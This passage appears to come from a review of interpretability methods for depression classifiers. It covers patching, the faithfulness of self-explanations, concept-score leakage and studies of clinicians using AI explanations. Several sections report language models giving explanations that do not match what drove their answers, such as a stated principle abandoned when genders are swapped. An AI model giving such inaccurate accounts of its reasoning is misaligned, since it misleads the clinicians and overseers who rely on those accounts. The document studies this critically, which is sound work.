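If patching one component lowers the output from 0.71 to 0.64, that component can pass on 0.07 of the 0.08 difference. The reverse experiment ablates a component, then restores its original activations at chosen words to measure how much of the ablation's effect this reverses. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) calls this same-prompt restoration.

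Large models have too many components to patch one by one, so researchers often use *attribution patching*, which estimates every effect from a single gradient calculation. For a component whose activations change by δ:

estimated effect = gradient × δ

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that most of the error comes from nonlinearity in the rest of the network, not from the component itself. They estimate the error as half the curvature times δ², then divide its absolute value by that of the original estimate. Suppose the gradient predicts a fall of 0.10 and the curvature term adds back 0.08. The corrected effect is a fall of 0.02, and the ratio of 0.8 indicates that the original estimate was unreliable. They recommend screening all components with the gradient estimate, which takes little compute, and correcting only those with a high ratio.

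#### Backup pathways

Patching can mislead when a network has several routes to the same answer, because a component may show no measured effect if another can do the same job. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes "massive redundancy" among attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between words. Researchers can remove most of them and keep performance within acceptable limits.

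Imagine that the "either" classifier represents insomnia in component A and low mood in component B. For a patient with both symptoms, patching A with activations from a person without insomnia leaves the output at 1, and so does patching B with activations from a person without low mood. Patching both gives 0. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose a four-run comparison that detects this:

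T = (both patched) − (only A patched) − (only B patched) + (neither patched)

If B's effect doesn't depend on A, T is zero. Here T is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so B's effect does depend on A. Patching components one at a time would not reveal this dependence.

When B receives input from A, patching A also changes B. A run that patches only A therefore has to hold B at its original value, which gives a direct effect of A. Letting B change in response gives the total effect.

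Kadu and colleagues measured T in GPT-2 Small for pairs of heads that help the model supply the recipient's name in a sentence where one of two named people gives something to the other. The typical T was only 2.62% of the later head's usual effect, although in a typical pair the largest single value reached 17.4%. Single-component results were therefore a good guide in that circuit, but this may not hold in a depression classifier, where many symptoms provide similar information.

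#### Unnatural states

A patched network may also be in a state that no real transcript would produce, much as SHAP can generate patients with impossible combinations of symptoms. The output then shows how the network behaves in a state it never normally enters. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that such states are common across many kinds of intervention, and that some experiments multiply a feature by as much as 15.

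The intervention sometimes gives the expected answer by switching on a normally dormant pathway. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). As a practical check, the software library *reward-lens* (2026) records a component's activations on ordinary text and flags a patched state more than two standard deviations from them, allowing for correlations. If a flagged patch also has a large effect, the library warns that the effect may be spurious. The check can miss problems, because each component could look normal while the combination does not.

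#### The chosen contrast

Every patching result depends on the text that supplies the replacement, so it matters here too whether that text says "I sleep fine" or never mentions sleep. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues distinguish comparing opposites from comparing presence with absence, and found that the choice changes which directions represent the concept. Zhang and Wang cite work by Méloux and others in which patching methods identified different components depending on the prompts and settings.

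A tester should therefore run both contrasts with several wordings of each. If a component affects the prediction only when the patient says "I sleep fine", it may be responding to the reassurance rather than the absence of insomnia.

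## Written reasons and symptom scores produced by the system

A large language model can classify a transcript and write a reason for its answer, which researchers call a self-explanation. For a participant who wakes at four in the morning, it might write that poor sleep and constant tiredness suggest depression. A clinician will find this explanation easier to use than a heatmap, but it is text the model generated rather than a record of how the model reached its answer.

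*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that self-explanations are "questionably faithful". A model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without separate access to information about that process. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer. Outputs vary between runs, so a single run isn't enough to determine whether an explanation is faithful.

Language models write one token at a time, so a reason written after the answer can't have influenced it. A reason written before the answer can influence it, but the model may still rely on something the reason leaves out.

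Song, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Does Rationale Quality Matter?*, trained small models to detect depression in Reddit posts and explain their answers. A larger model wrote ten candidate explanations for each depressive post, GPT-4o scored how well each fitted the DSM-5 criteria, and the small model learned from the best. With GPT-4o as the larger model and Mistral-7B as the small one, selecting explanations this way raised accuracy from 86.57% to 91.02%. Human raters found the explanations more professional. But each training example gave the label before the explanation, so the small model learned to explain an answer it had already written. The selection favoured explanations that resemble a psychiatrist's reasoning, whether or not the small model uses the DSM-5 criteria.

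### What the dataset of 1,017 posts measures

Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025), in *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, had mental health professionals mark the telling phrases in 1,017 social media posts and assign symptoms from a list of 12. Three language models then explained whether each post showed signs of depression. The score for an explanation was:

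quality = 0.3 × share of marked phrases it contains + 0.4 × F1 for the symptoms it names + 0.3 × coherence ÷ 5

| Model | Examples in the prompt? | Marked phrases | Symptom F1 | Coherence (of 5) | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.618 | 0.546 | 4.932 | 0.700 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 0.464 | 0.588 | 4.936 | 0.671 |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | 0.578 | 0.587 | 4.987 | 0.707 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 0.454 | 0.592 | 4.952 | 0.670 |
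| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 0.569 | 0.626 | 4.934 | 0.717 |

Bolegave and Bhattacharya call the share of marked phrases "faithfulness", meaning faithfulness to the evidence in the post. They never change a post to see whether the model's answer changes, so their score measures plausibility, as overlap scores for heatmaps do.

A model can also score well by quoting everything. In one published example, Claude's explanation quotes every clause of the post, so it includes all five phrases the experts marked but doesn't show which clauses affected the answer. The coherence ratings don't help either, because they came from GPT-4.1, one of the three models under test, and were so uniformly high that they added about 0.30 to every total.

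The expert marks would still be useful for a causal test because they show which phrases to rewrite to remove a symptom. A tester could then check whether the model's answer depends on the symptoms named in its explanation.

### Causal diagnosticity: testing the faithfulness metrics

Researchers have proposed many automatic metrics for the faithfulness of written explanations. To find out whether a metric works, one needs explanations whose faithfulness is already known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, produce them by editing the model:

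1. Take a question such as "Is Rihanna a singer?"
2. Edit one copy of a language model to treat Rihanna as a researcher, and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should now answer no.
3. Write one explanation that says she is a researcher and one that says she is a lawyer.
4. Apply the metric to both explanations for the first copy.
5. Count a success if the "researcher" explanation gets the higher score.

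*Causal diagnosticity* is the share of successes over many such pairs, and guessing would give 0.5. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava made the edits by putting the new facts in the prompt. They used four tasks (checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and reasoning in several steps) and two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which gives eight results for each metric:

| Metric | What it checks | Average | Range |
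|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, reason before answer | whether the same input words have high SHAP scores for the answer and the reason | 0.56 | 0.32–0.94 |
| Paraphrasing | whether the answer stays the same when the reason is in other words | 0.55 | 0.51–0.61 |
| CC-SHAP, reason after answer | as above | 0.55 | 0.35–0.90 |
| Adding mistakes | whether errors in the reason change the answer | 0.51 | 0.41–0.60 |
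| Filler tokens | whether dots in place of the reason change the answer | 0.49 | 0.27–0.82 |
| Early answering | whether cutting the reason short changes the answer | 0.46 | 0.29–0.75 |
| Simulatability | whether the reason helps another model predict the answer | 0.02 | 0.01–0.08 |
| Counterfactual edits | whether the reason mentions an inserted word that changed the answer | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Simulatability and counterfactual edits usually give both explanations the same coarse result, and a tie counts as a failure, so a score near zero doesn't mean that a metric rates unfaithful explanations higher. Metrics that measure how far the answer's probability moves do much better than versions that record only whether the answer changed. For filler tokens on fact checking, the score rose from 0.008 to 0.824 with Qwen, but the finer version scored only 0.28 with Gemma.

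Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric. It scored above 0.5 in all eight results, though significantly so in only five, and never exceeded 0.61. CC-SHAP scored 0.94 on the analogy task, but the edits for that task often failed. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by measuring whether the model gave the supposedly faithful explanation a higher probability than the other one. On analogies, it did so less than half of the time, so it is unclear which explanation should have received the better score.

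The test used small models and general-knowledge questions, although four of the metrics did not clearly improve on models of up to 72 billion parameters. A good score on one of these metrics is therefore weak evidence that a written explanation of a depression score is faithful. A developer could run the same test on depression by training one classifier on data in which only insomnia predicts the label, and another on data in which only hopelessness does. When both classifiers flag a participant, a useful metric should give each classifier's higher score to the explanation that names the symptom that predicted the label in its training data.

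### Counterfactuals that models write for themselves

A clinician might ask the model what would have to be different about a patient for it not to flag them. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can answer such questions about heart disease, income and house prices. Each heart patient had only an age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol level, which gave 1,936 possible patients. Mayne and colleagues ran the model on all of them, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each prediction.

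When asked only for a change that would reverse the prediction, OpenAI's o3 always gave one that worked. But on heart disease it overshot the smallest sufficient change by an average of half the full range of the data, and in 34% of cases it chose the most extreme patient available. When asked for the smallest change, o3 gave answers very close to the original, but only about 40% of them reversed the prediction. For depression, an answer to the first request would be "I wouldn't have flagged someone with no symptoms at all", which is true but useless. An answer to the second would be "I wouldn't have flagged someone who slept one hour more", which would tell the reader more but would often be false.

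o3 always picked the closest of four candidates correctly, so arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. In 30 reasoning traces from another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, Mayne and colleagues found no attempt to predict the model's own answer to the edited case. Telling the model to make that prediction raised the share of successful minimal changes only from 21.44% to 23.34%.

Larger models do better on text. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to edit film reviews and pairs of sentences so that the models' own predictions would change. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The researchers could not measure how much larger each edit was than the smallest one that would have worked, because finding the smallest would require running the model on every possible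 film review.

Another prompt made the model identify the key evidence before editing it. The edits overlapped more with evidence that people had marked but changed the model's prediction less often. A developer who judged prompts by agreement with clinicians could easily choose the one with the less faithful explanations.

### Explanations that help people predict the model

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a different test. A second model, the predictor, sees a case and the first model's answer. It then predicts the first model's answer to a similar case, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is:

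normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. The gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across 18 models, using 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Among the datasets, the average gain was lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0%) and highest for diabetes (42.8%).

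Both findings can hold because the tasks differ, and an explanation can identify roughly what matters without giving the exact cutoff. Suppose a model flags a heart patient and writes that high blood pressure was the main reason. This helps a reader guess that a similar patient with normal blood pressure would not be flagged. It doesn't help the reader work out whether the answer changes at 128 or at 118, which the 2025 test required. The 2026 study also grouped numbers into categories such as "normal blood pressure" and used newer models, both of which may have made its task easier.

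The 2026 result is also an average, and between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the similar case wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and its stated principle was to avoid active intervention. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the four men.

Most of the gain remained when Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and for the other four families it fell by less. The drop is evidence that self-explanations contain something specific to the model, but about nine tenths of the benefit came from the kind of reasoning that any capable model would offer for that answer.

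*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) likewise found that explanations help both people and language-model judges, but that the benefit depends on how researchers construct the similar cases. For depression, these cases would have to be realistic interviews, such as one in which the patient sleeps well but is still exhausted. A clinician who could predict the classifier's answers to them would have learned something useful about it, even if the explanation for the current patient were wrong.

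### A regression on 23 readable scores

Some systems avoid explaining a decision afterwards by making it depend on scores that people can read. Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, gave Llama 3.1-70B an interview and asked it 23 questions, one at a time. Each answer was a number from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("extremely"). Eight questions cover the PHQ-8 problems, five cover language (such as how negative the participant sounds), and ten cover distorted thinking, such as expecting disaster without good evidence. A linear regression then predicts the PHQ-8 total:

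predicted PHQ-8 = constant + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₂₃z₂₃

Each z is a score in standard deviations above or below the average, and each w is a weight that the regression learned from 140 DAIC-WOZ interviews. Lee and colleagues compared this system with two alternatives, and used a regression to turn the answers into PHQ-8 predictions in every case. The table shows the mean absolute error, the average distance from the true total on the 24-point scale:

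| Questions to the language model | DAIC-WOZ (46 people) | E-DAIC (86 people) |
|---|---|---|
| the 23 questions | 2.91 | 2.86 |
| one question about overall severity | 3.51 | 3.87 |
| ten questions unrelated to depression | 5.12 | 5.45 |

The readable system was therefore also more accurate. The size of its advantage is uncertain, especially on the 46 DAIC-WOZ interviews. Its error on those interviews ranged from 2.85 to 3.45 over ten runs with some randomness in Llama's answers, and was 3.22 with a reworded prompt. Using only the eight symptom questions gave an error of 2.97, so the other 15 questions added little on that dataset.

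The regression step is transparent. If the sleep score is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its weight is 0.8, it adds 1.2 points to the prediction. But the regression doesn't show why Llama gave the participant a 7 for sleep. The prompt contains the whole interview, including Ellie's questions, and asks for only the number. The 7 might reflect "I wake at four", Ellie's follow-up question, or a general impression that the participant is unwell.

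Lee and colleagues compared the eight symptom scores with the participants' own answers to the matching PHQ-8 questions, and seven correlated. The exception was slowed or restless movement, which is hard to judge from a transcript. The researchers had nothing to compare the ten distorted-thinking scores with. These checks show that most symptom scores are roughly accurate, but they don't show which parts of the interview produced them.

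Llama gave 137 of the 140 training participants the same score, an 8, for how much they talked about themselves rather than others. If the other three had all received a 7, they would have been almost seven standard deviations below average. Even a small weight on this score could then considerably change the predictions for those three, but it would barely affect the predictions for anyone else.

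### Three rankings of the same features

Lee and colleagues use *structure coefficients*, the correlation between each score and the model's prediction, to show which scores matter. The coefficients were highest for depressed mood (0.89), negative sentiment (0.83) and disturbed sleep (0.82). Lee and colleagues prefer structure coefficients to regression weights and ablation because correlated features make the other two hard to interpret.

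An invented regression with three features shows how the methods can disagree. Mood and negative sentiment have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, while sleep is unrelated to both. The model is:

predicted PHQ-8 = 7 + 3 × mood + 0 × sentiment + 2 × sleep

Suppose also that these are the best possible weights. A tester can ablate a feature either by setting it to its average and keeping the other weights, or by removing it and refitting the regression.

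| Feature | Weight | Structure coefficient | Rise in squared error, weights kept | Rise in squared error, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mood | 3 | 0.83 | 9.0 | 1.7 |
| sleep | 2 | 0.55 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| sentiment | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

The structure coefficients rank sentiment second, although the model multiplies it by zero. Sentiment correlates with the prediction only because it correlates with mood. Refitting ranks sleep first because sentiment can replace most of the information in mood, but no other feature can replace the information in sleep.

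This model is linear, so its weights describe its computation, and a feature's contribution to one patient's prediction is its weight multiplied by the patient's standardized score. Ablating features without refitting the weights gives the same ranking here, but it measures the change in error rather than in the prediction. A regression with 23 features and 140 interviews has probably learned some unhelpful weights, which this kind of ablation could miss.

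Lee and colleagues reasonably distrust the weights as findings about depression, since retraining could move much of the weight between correlated features such as mood and sentiment. Structure coefficients are more stable and better show which features accompany a high prediction. But only the weights let a clinician decompose each prediction into contributions, though Lee and colleagues say the regression and the structure coefficients do this together. The decomposition from the weights is exact for the model the clinician is using.

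### Scores that carry more than the symptom

Lee and colleagues' system resembles a *concept bottleneck model*, which predicts named concepts and then bases its decision on them. *Towards Explainable Depression Detection* (Mahdavinejad, Adibi and colleagues, 2025) describes a related classifier for tweets that relies on the distances between a user's profile and typical examples of users and symptoms. In such systems, a score labelled "insomnia" may contain other information that helps predict depression. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) call this *leakage* in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*.

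One of their experiments uses the same rule as the "either" classifier, and the model learns the concepts and the label together. When training put little emphasis on getting the concepts right, the score for one concept strongly predicted both the label and the other concept. With insomnia and low mood, the result might look like this:

| Insomnia? | Low mood? | Correct decision | Insomnia score |
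|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | don't flag | 0.05 |
| no | yes | flag | 0.35 |
| yes | no | flag | 0.90 |
| yes | yes | flag | 0.95 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the insomnia score correctly identifies who has insomnia, so an accuracy test would show no errors. But the model's last step could flag everyone with an insomnia score above 0.20 and get every decision right without using the low-mood score. It would flag the second person for "insomnia", which that person doesn't have.

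*CBM-Bench* (2026) gives the formula for a leakage score that follows Parisini and colleagues' approach. For one concept:

leakage = [I(predicted concept; label) − I(true concept; label)] ÷ H(label), or 0 if this is negative

I is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and H is the total uncertainty about the label. If the four kinds of people in the table are equally common, knowing whether someone truly has insomnia removes 38% of the uncertainty about the decision. Knowing the insomnia score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.62.

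Leakage makes it unsafe to correct a score by hand. Suppose a clinician knows a patient wakes at four because of a newborn, and changes the sleep score from 7 to 2. If the 7 also contained information about hopelessness, the correction removes that too, and the predicted severity falls too far. Parisini and colleagues give a similar example, in which a cancer model has concepts only for the local tumour, but the scores for those concepts also encode information about its spread.

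They find that leakage is more likely when the list of concepts is incomplete or the scores can carry extra information. Their strictest design converts each concept to yes or no and trains the last step on the true concepts instead of the predicted ones. This prevents the last step from learning to use hidden information, although it may reduce accuracy.

Lee and colleagues did not train Llama on the PHQ-8 labels, so nothing pushed it to encode those labels in its symptom scores. But an overall impression could still affect each score, which is called a *halo effect* in human raters. The regression learned from Llama's scores rather than from true symptoms, so it could use any such impression.

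A high correlation between symptom scores can't establish a halo effect, because the symptoms often occur together. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) makes this point about essays, where good writers tend to do well on every trait. It measures the correlation left over after fitting a statistical model to the scores. This leftover correlation averaged 0.26 for language models and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Human raters also showed some halo effect, and the figures depended heavily on how the researchers fitted the statistical model.

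Lee and colleagues' results include some evidence against a strong halo effect, in which Llama would raise every symptom score for anyone who seemed depressed. The appetite score correlated only weakly with most of the other scores, and the questions unrelated to depression predicted PHQ-8 poorly. But appetite is a fairly concrete topic, and a general impression may have more influence on vaguer questions, such as whether the participant ignores positive events.

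Errors can also differ between symptoms. *ADAPTS* (2026) compares language models' ratings on the Hamilton scale with experts' ratings. All the models overestimated insomnia and anxiety, while the best ones had almost no bias on guilt. Adding one point to everyone's insomnia score would do no harm in a regression, which would learn a lower constant. Adding more for people who seem depressed would be a problem, because the insomnia score would then contain information about depression in general.

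Language models can infer depression from less direct evidence. Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, recorded two interviews with each of 110 people. One asked directly about the symptoms of depression, and the other covered their life history, including broad questions about sleep and health. Models that read the direct interview predicted its depression score almost perfectly. But predictions from either interview correlated about equally with scores on a separate PHQ-9 questionnaire, at roughly 0.54. A high sleep score could therefore be a reasonable inference from a troubled life history, which may help accuracy but isn't what a clinician would take "sleep: 7" to mean.

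### How to test a symptom score

The participants' own PHQ-8 answers in DAIC-WOZ allow an easy first check. If Llama's appetite score predicts the total much better than the participant's own appetite answer does, the score may contain information about other symptoms. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a similar comparison, starting with the concepts least related to the label because these should contain little information about it. Here the result would only be suggestive, because a score from 0 to 10 could predict better than an answer from 0 to 3 simply by measuring appetite more finely.

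*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes another check for models trained on symptom labels. The tester shuffles these labels among the training examples and retrains the model. The shuffled labels have no connection to the inputs or outcomes, so a model that still predicts the outcome well must be passing information some other way.

A low leakage score doesn't establish that a model's decision depends on its concepts, because the decision may bypass them. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one type of image model had a leakage score of 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck model, because it predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts. Lee and colleagues' regression can't bypass its 23 scores, since they are its only inputs.

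The strongest test is to edit the interview and ask the sleep question again. Invented results might be:

| Version of the interview | Sleep score |
|---|---|
| original, with poor sleep and hopelessness | 7 |
| hopelessness removed, remarks about sleep unchanged | 4 |
| participant sleeps well, hopelessness unchanged | 4 |

The remarks about hopelessness account for as much of this sleep score as the remarks about sleep do. Swapping Ellie's questions would similarly show whether her follow-ups affect the score. These edits need the same controls as any other test of this kind, including a version that only rewords the original.

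Asking all 23 questions again would also show how much the patient's sleep affects the final prediction. Suppose good sleep lowers the sleep score by five points, and this alone lowers the predicted PHQ-8 by 1.5 points. If Llama also gives lower scores for fatigue, mood and negative sentiment, the prediction might fall by 4 points in total. The regression weight for sleep accounts for only the 1.5-point drop, because it measures the effect of sleep with the other 22 scores held fixed.

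## Experiments on clinicians who see explanations

A faithful explanation doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions, so researchers also study how people use explanations. They typically show clinicians written cases and a prediction, with or without an explanation, and deliberately make some of the predictions wrong. None of the experiments below gave clinicians a depression classifier's score with an explanation and checked their decisions against diagnoses. The closest ones concern treatment for depression, and several others come from radiology and dermatology.

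### Choosing an antidepressant

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, 2021) asked 220 US clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without a recommendation, eight with a good one and four with a bad one. Five experts had already scored 24 drugs for each patient from 0 (worst choice) to 1 (best choice), and each clinician's choice received the score the experts had most often given that drug for that patient.

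Some recommendations had no explanation. Others came with a "placebo", which said only that they were based on the patient's diagnosis codes, with four features of the patient's history, or with prescribing rules, such as favouring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. The average scores were:

| Explanation | Good recommendation | Bad recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
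| features of the history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians averaged 0.357 without a recommendation, 0.384 overall with good recommendations (not a significant improvement), and 0.299 with bad ones (a significant decline). They were about equally confident in all three situations.

Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can worsen *overreliance*, which *Show me the evidence* (2026) defines as accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or inappropriately leaving a decision to the system. Their evidence is thin. Testing this conclusion requires comparing bad recommendations with and without an explanation, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two overlap heavily (0.214–0.310 with a list of features, 0.250–0.345 without an explanation). Clinicians did significantly worse with a bad recommendation and a list of features than with no recommendation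 (0.262 against 0.357), but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation. The experiment is better evidence that explanations failed to protect clinicians from bad advice.

The experiment by Jacobs and colleagues also can't show whether faithful explanations would have done better, because they made up the recommendations, so there was no model for an explanation to describe.

### Heatmaps of deliberately biased models

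Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, used real models, some of which they had trained to be biased. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. Half of them saw heatmaps of the chest X-ray along with the predictions. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The changes from that baseline, in percentage points, were:

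| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased models, the heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have lowered accuracy slightly or prevented more than half of the loss caused by the biased models, but they clearly didn't prevent all of it.

One experiment came closer than the others to testing a faithful explanation. Its model predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Because a heatmap shows where the model found something but not what it found, a clinician still had to realise that highlighted bone meant the model was using age.

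A clinician who does spot the problem also needs to know what the model would have predicted without it, which a heatmap can't show. For the made-up classifier that responds to Ellie's follow-up question about sleep, a heatmap could correctly show the question in deep red, but even a suspicious clinician couldn't tell from the colour that the classifier wouldn't have flagged the person without that question.

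Heatmaps may also add little when the model is good. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The last increase was not significant.

### Trust, agreement, accuracy and catching errors

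Researchers use several outcomes to judge whether an explanation "works", and these can move in different directions. Imagine a classifier that is right about 70 of 100 patients and wrong about the other 30. A clinician makes a yes-or-no decision about each patient, first with only the score and later, for a similar group, with an explanation:

| Outcome | Score only | Score and explanation |
|---|---|---|
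| trust in the classifier (of 5) | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| decisions that agree with the classifier | 75 | 88 |
| correct decisions | 75 | 76 |
| wrong predictions caught | 15 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

With the explanation, the clinician follows seven more correct predictions and six more wrong ones. Accuracy hardly changes and the clinician becomes much worse at catching errors, but trust and agreement rise considerably, so researchers who measured only trust would judge the explanation a success.

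In Jacobs and colleagues' experiment, clinicians who knew more about machine learning tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful. But those who were extremely familiar with it chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not familiar at all. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that dermatologists who were more inclined to trust technology were more likely to follow correct advice, but also more likely to abandon a correct decision after receiving wrong advice.

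*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, found higher trust, confidence or willingness to adopt the system in 28 of 57 studies, but positive changes in behaviour in only 11. The second figure may overstate the improvement, because the positive changes include fewer overrides and fewer second opinions, which are improvements only if the AI was right.

The results also depend on the choice of cases. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, as the paper acknowledges. If all the advice is correct, anything that makes people follow it more often will make them more accurate.

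Clinicians trusting a model more after seeing its explanations isn't evidence that the explanations are faithful, because clinicians can't see whether they match the model. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a review, describes doctors who felt comfortable with a psychiatric decision tool partly because its recommendations "never surprised" them. This shows that the tool agreed with the doctors. A heatmap made from psychiatrists' own markings would be just as unsurprising, even if it didn't reflect how the model worked.

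### Reasons written by language models

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 Chinese medical students each chose drugs for patients in 15 cases. GPT-4o recommended a drug and was right about 73% of the time. Half of the students also saw its reasons. Seeing the reasons raised students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the recommendation was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the recommendation was wrong.

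The average effect depends on how often the AI is right:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 = +3.3 points

If the two effects stayed the same, the reasons would help on average whenever the AI was right more than 44% of the time. That threshold is easy to meet in many tasks, but not in depression screening. In the primary-care study described earlier, a classifier that predicted PHQ-9 scores perfectly would have been right about the diagnosis for only 35% of the people it flagged. At that rate, the same calculation gives a loss of about one point. Effects measured on students choosing drugs may not apply to clinicians assessing depression, but the example shows why reasons that help on average in one task can do harm in another.

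The reasons also made students more certain when the AI was wrong. Their certainty rose from 0.840 to 0.886, on a scale where 1 means putting everything on one drug. Showing the AI's probabilities didn't help. When the AI was wrong, the reasons lowered accuracy by 6.6 points if students also saw probabilities and by 3.1 points if they saw a single recommendation.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) report the most favorable result for explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

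Differences in GPT-4's diagnostic accuracy may explain part of the second gap. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it didn't. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for correct diagnoses and explanations. But among the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format, the advantage was no longer significant (94.0% against 89.6%).

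In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists adopted the model's wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning. Without it, they adopted them 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct. These figures give little support to the paper's conclusion that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from accepting correct diagnoses more readily. A list of five possible diagnoses was worse, since radiologists adopted its first choice at least 63% of the time when that choice was wrong.

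These reasons can be useful for teaching whether or not they are faithful to the model. One of GPT-4o's explanations in the drug study listed the patient's cholesterol results next to the recommended limits. A student could learn from this even if the limits had played no part in GPT-4o's choice.

### Does expertise protect clinicians?

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared predictions shown alone with predictions accompanied by heatmaps, similar images or written reasons from GPT-4V. The written reasons most influenced the 623 members of the public who judged whether moles were cancerous. Correct predictions raised their accuracy by 13.4 points with written reasons and 8.6 points alone, while wrong predictions lowered it by 21.1 points with written reasons and 14.6 points alone.

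The 153 primary care physicians named skin diseases from photographs, a much harder task. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with predictions alone and 17.7 with written reasons, but the difference between the two gains was not significant. The reasons did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy.

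Xu and colleagues describe the physicians as resilient to wrong predictions. In Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the lead author suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it. But without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong predictions could not lower their accuracy much. The public started at about 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups directly.

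*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong advice. When a supposed AI product suggested the wrong category for a mammogram, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. In Khanna and colleagues' study, students who were skilled and suitably uncertain were harmed most by reasons given for wrong advice, losing 12.4 points. Psychiatrists' training is therefore not a safe substitute for testing the explanations on them.

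### Depression decisions in primary care

In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 420 US primary care physicians a case of possible depression or ADHD. The physicians made an initial judgement, read about an AI tool, saw its recommendation and then decided whether to prescribe an antidepressant or refer the patient.

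Of the physicians who had first decided against treatment, 66.7% changed their minds when the AI recommended it. Because 18.2% did so even when the AI agreed with them, the recommendation seems to account for the change in nearly half of these physicians. Yet only 26.7% said they would have decided differently without it. When the AI recommended against treatment, only 21.6% of physicians who had favoured it changed their minds. If this pattern holds for screening, a false alarm would influence clinicians more than a false reassurance.

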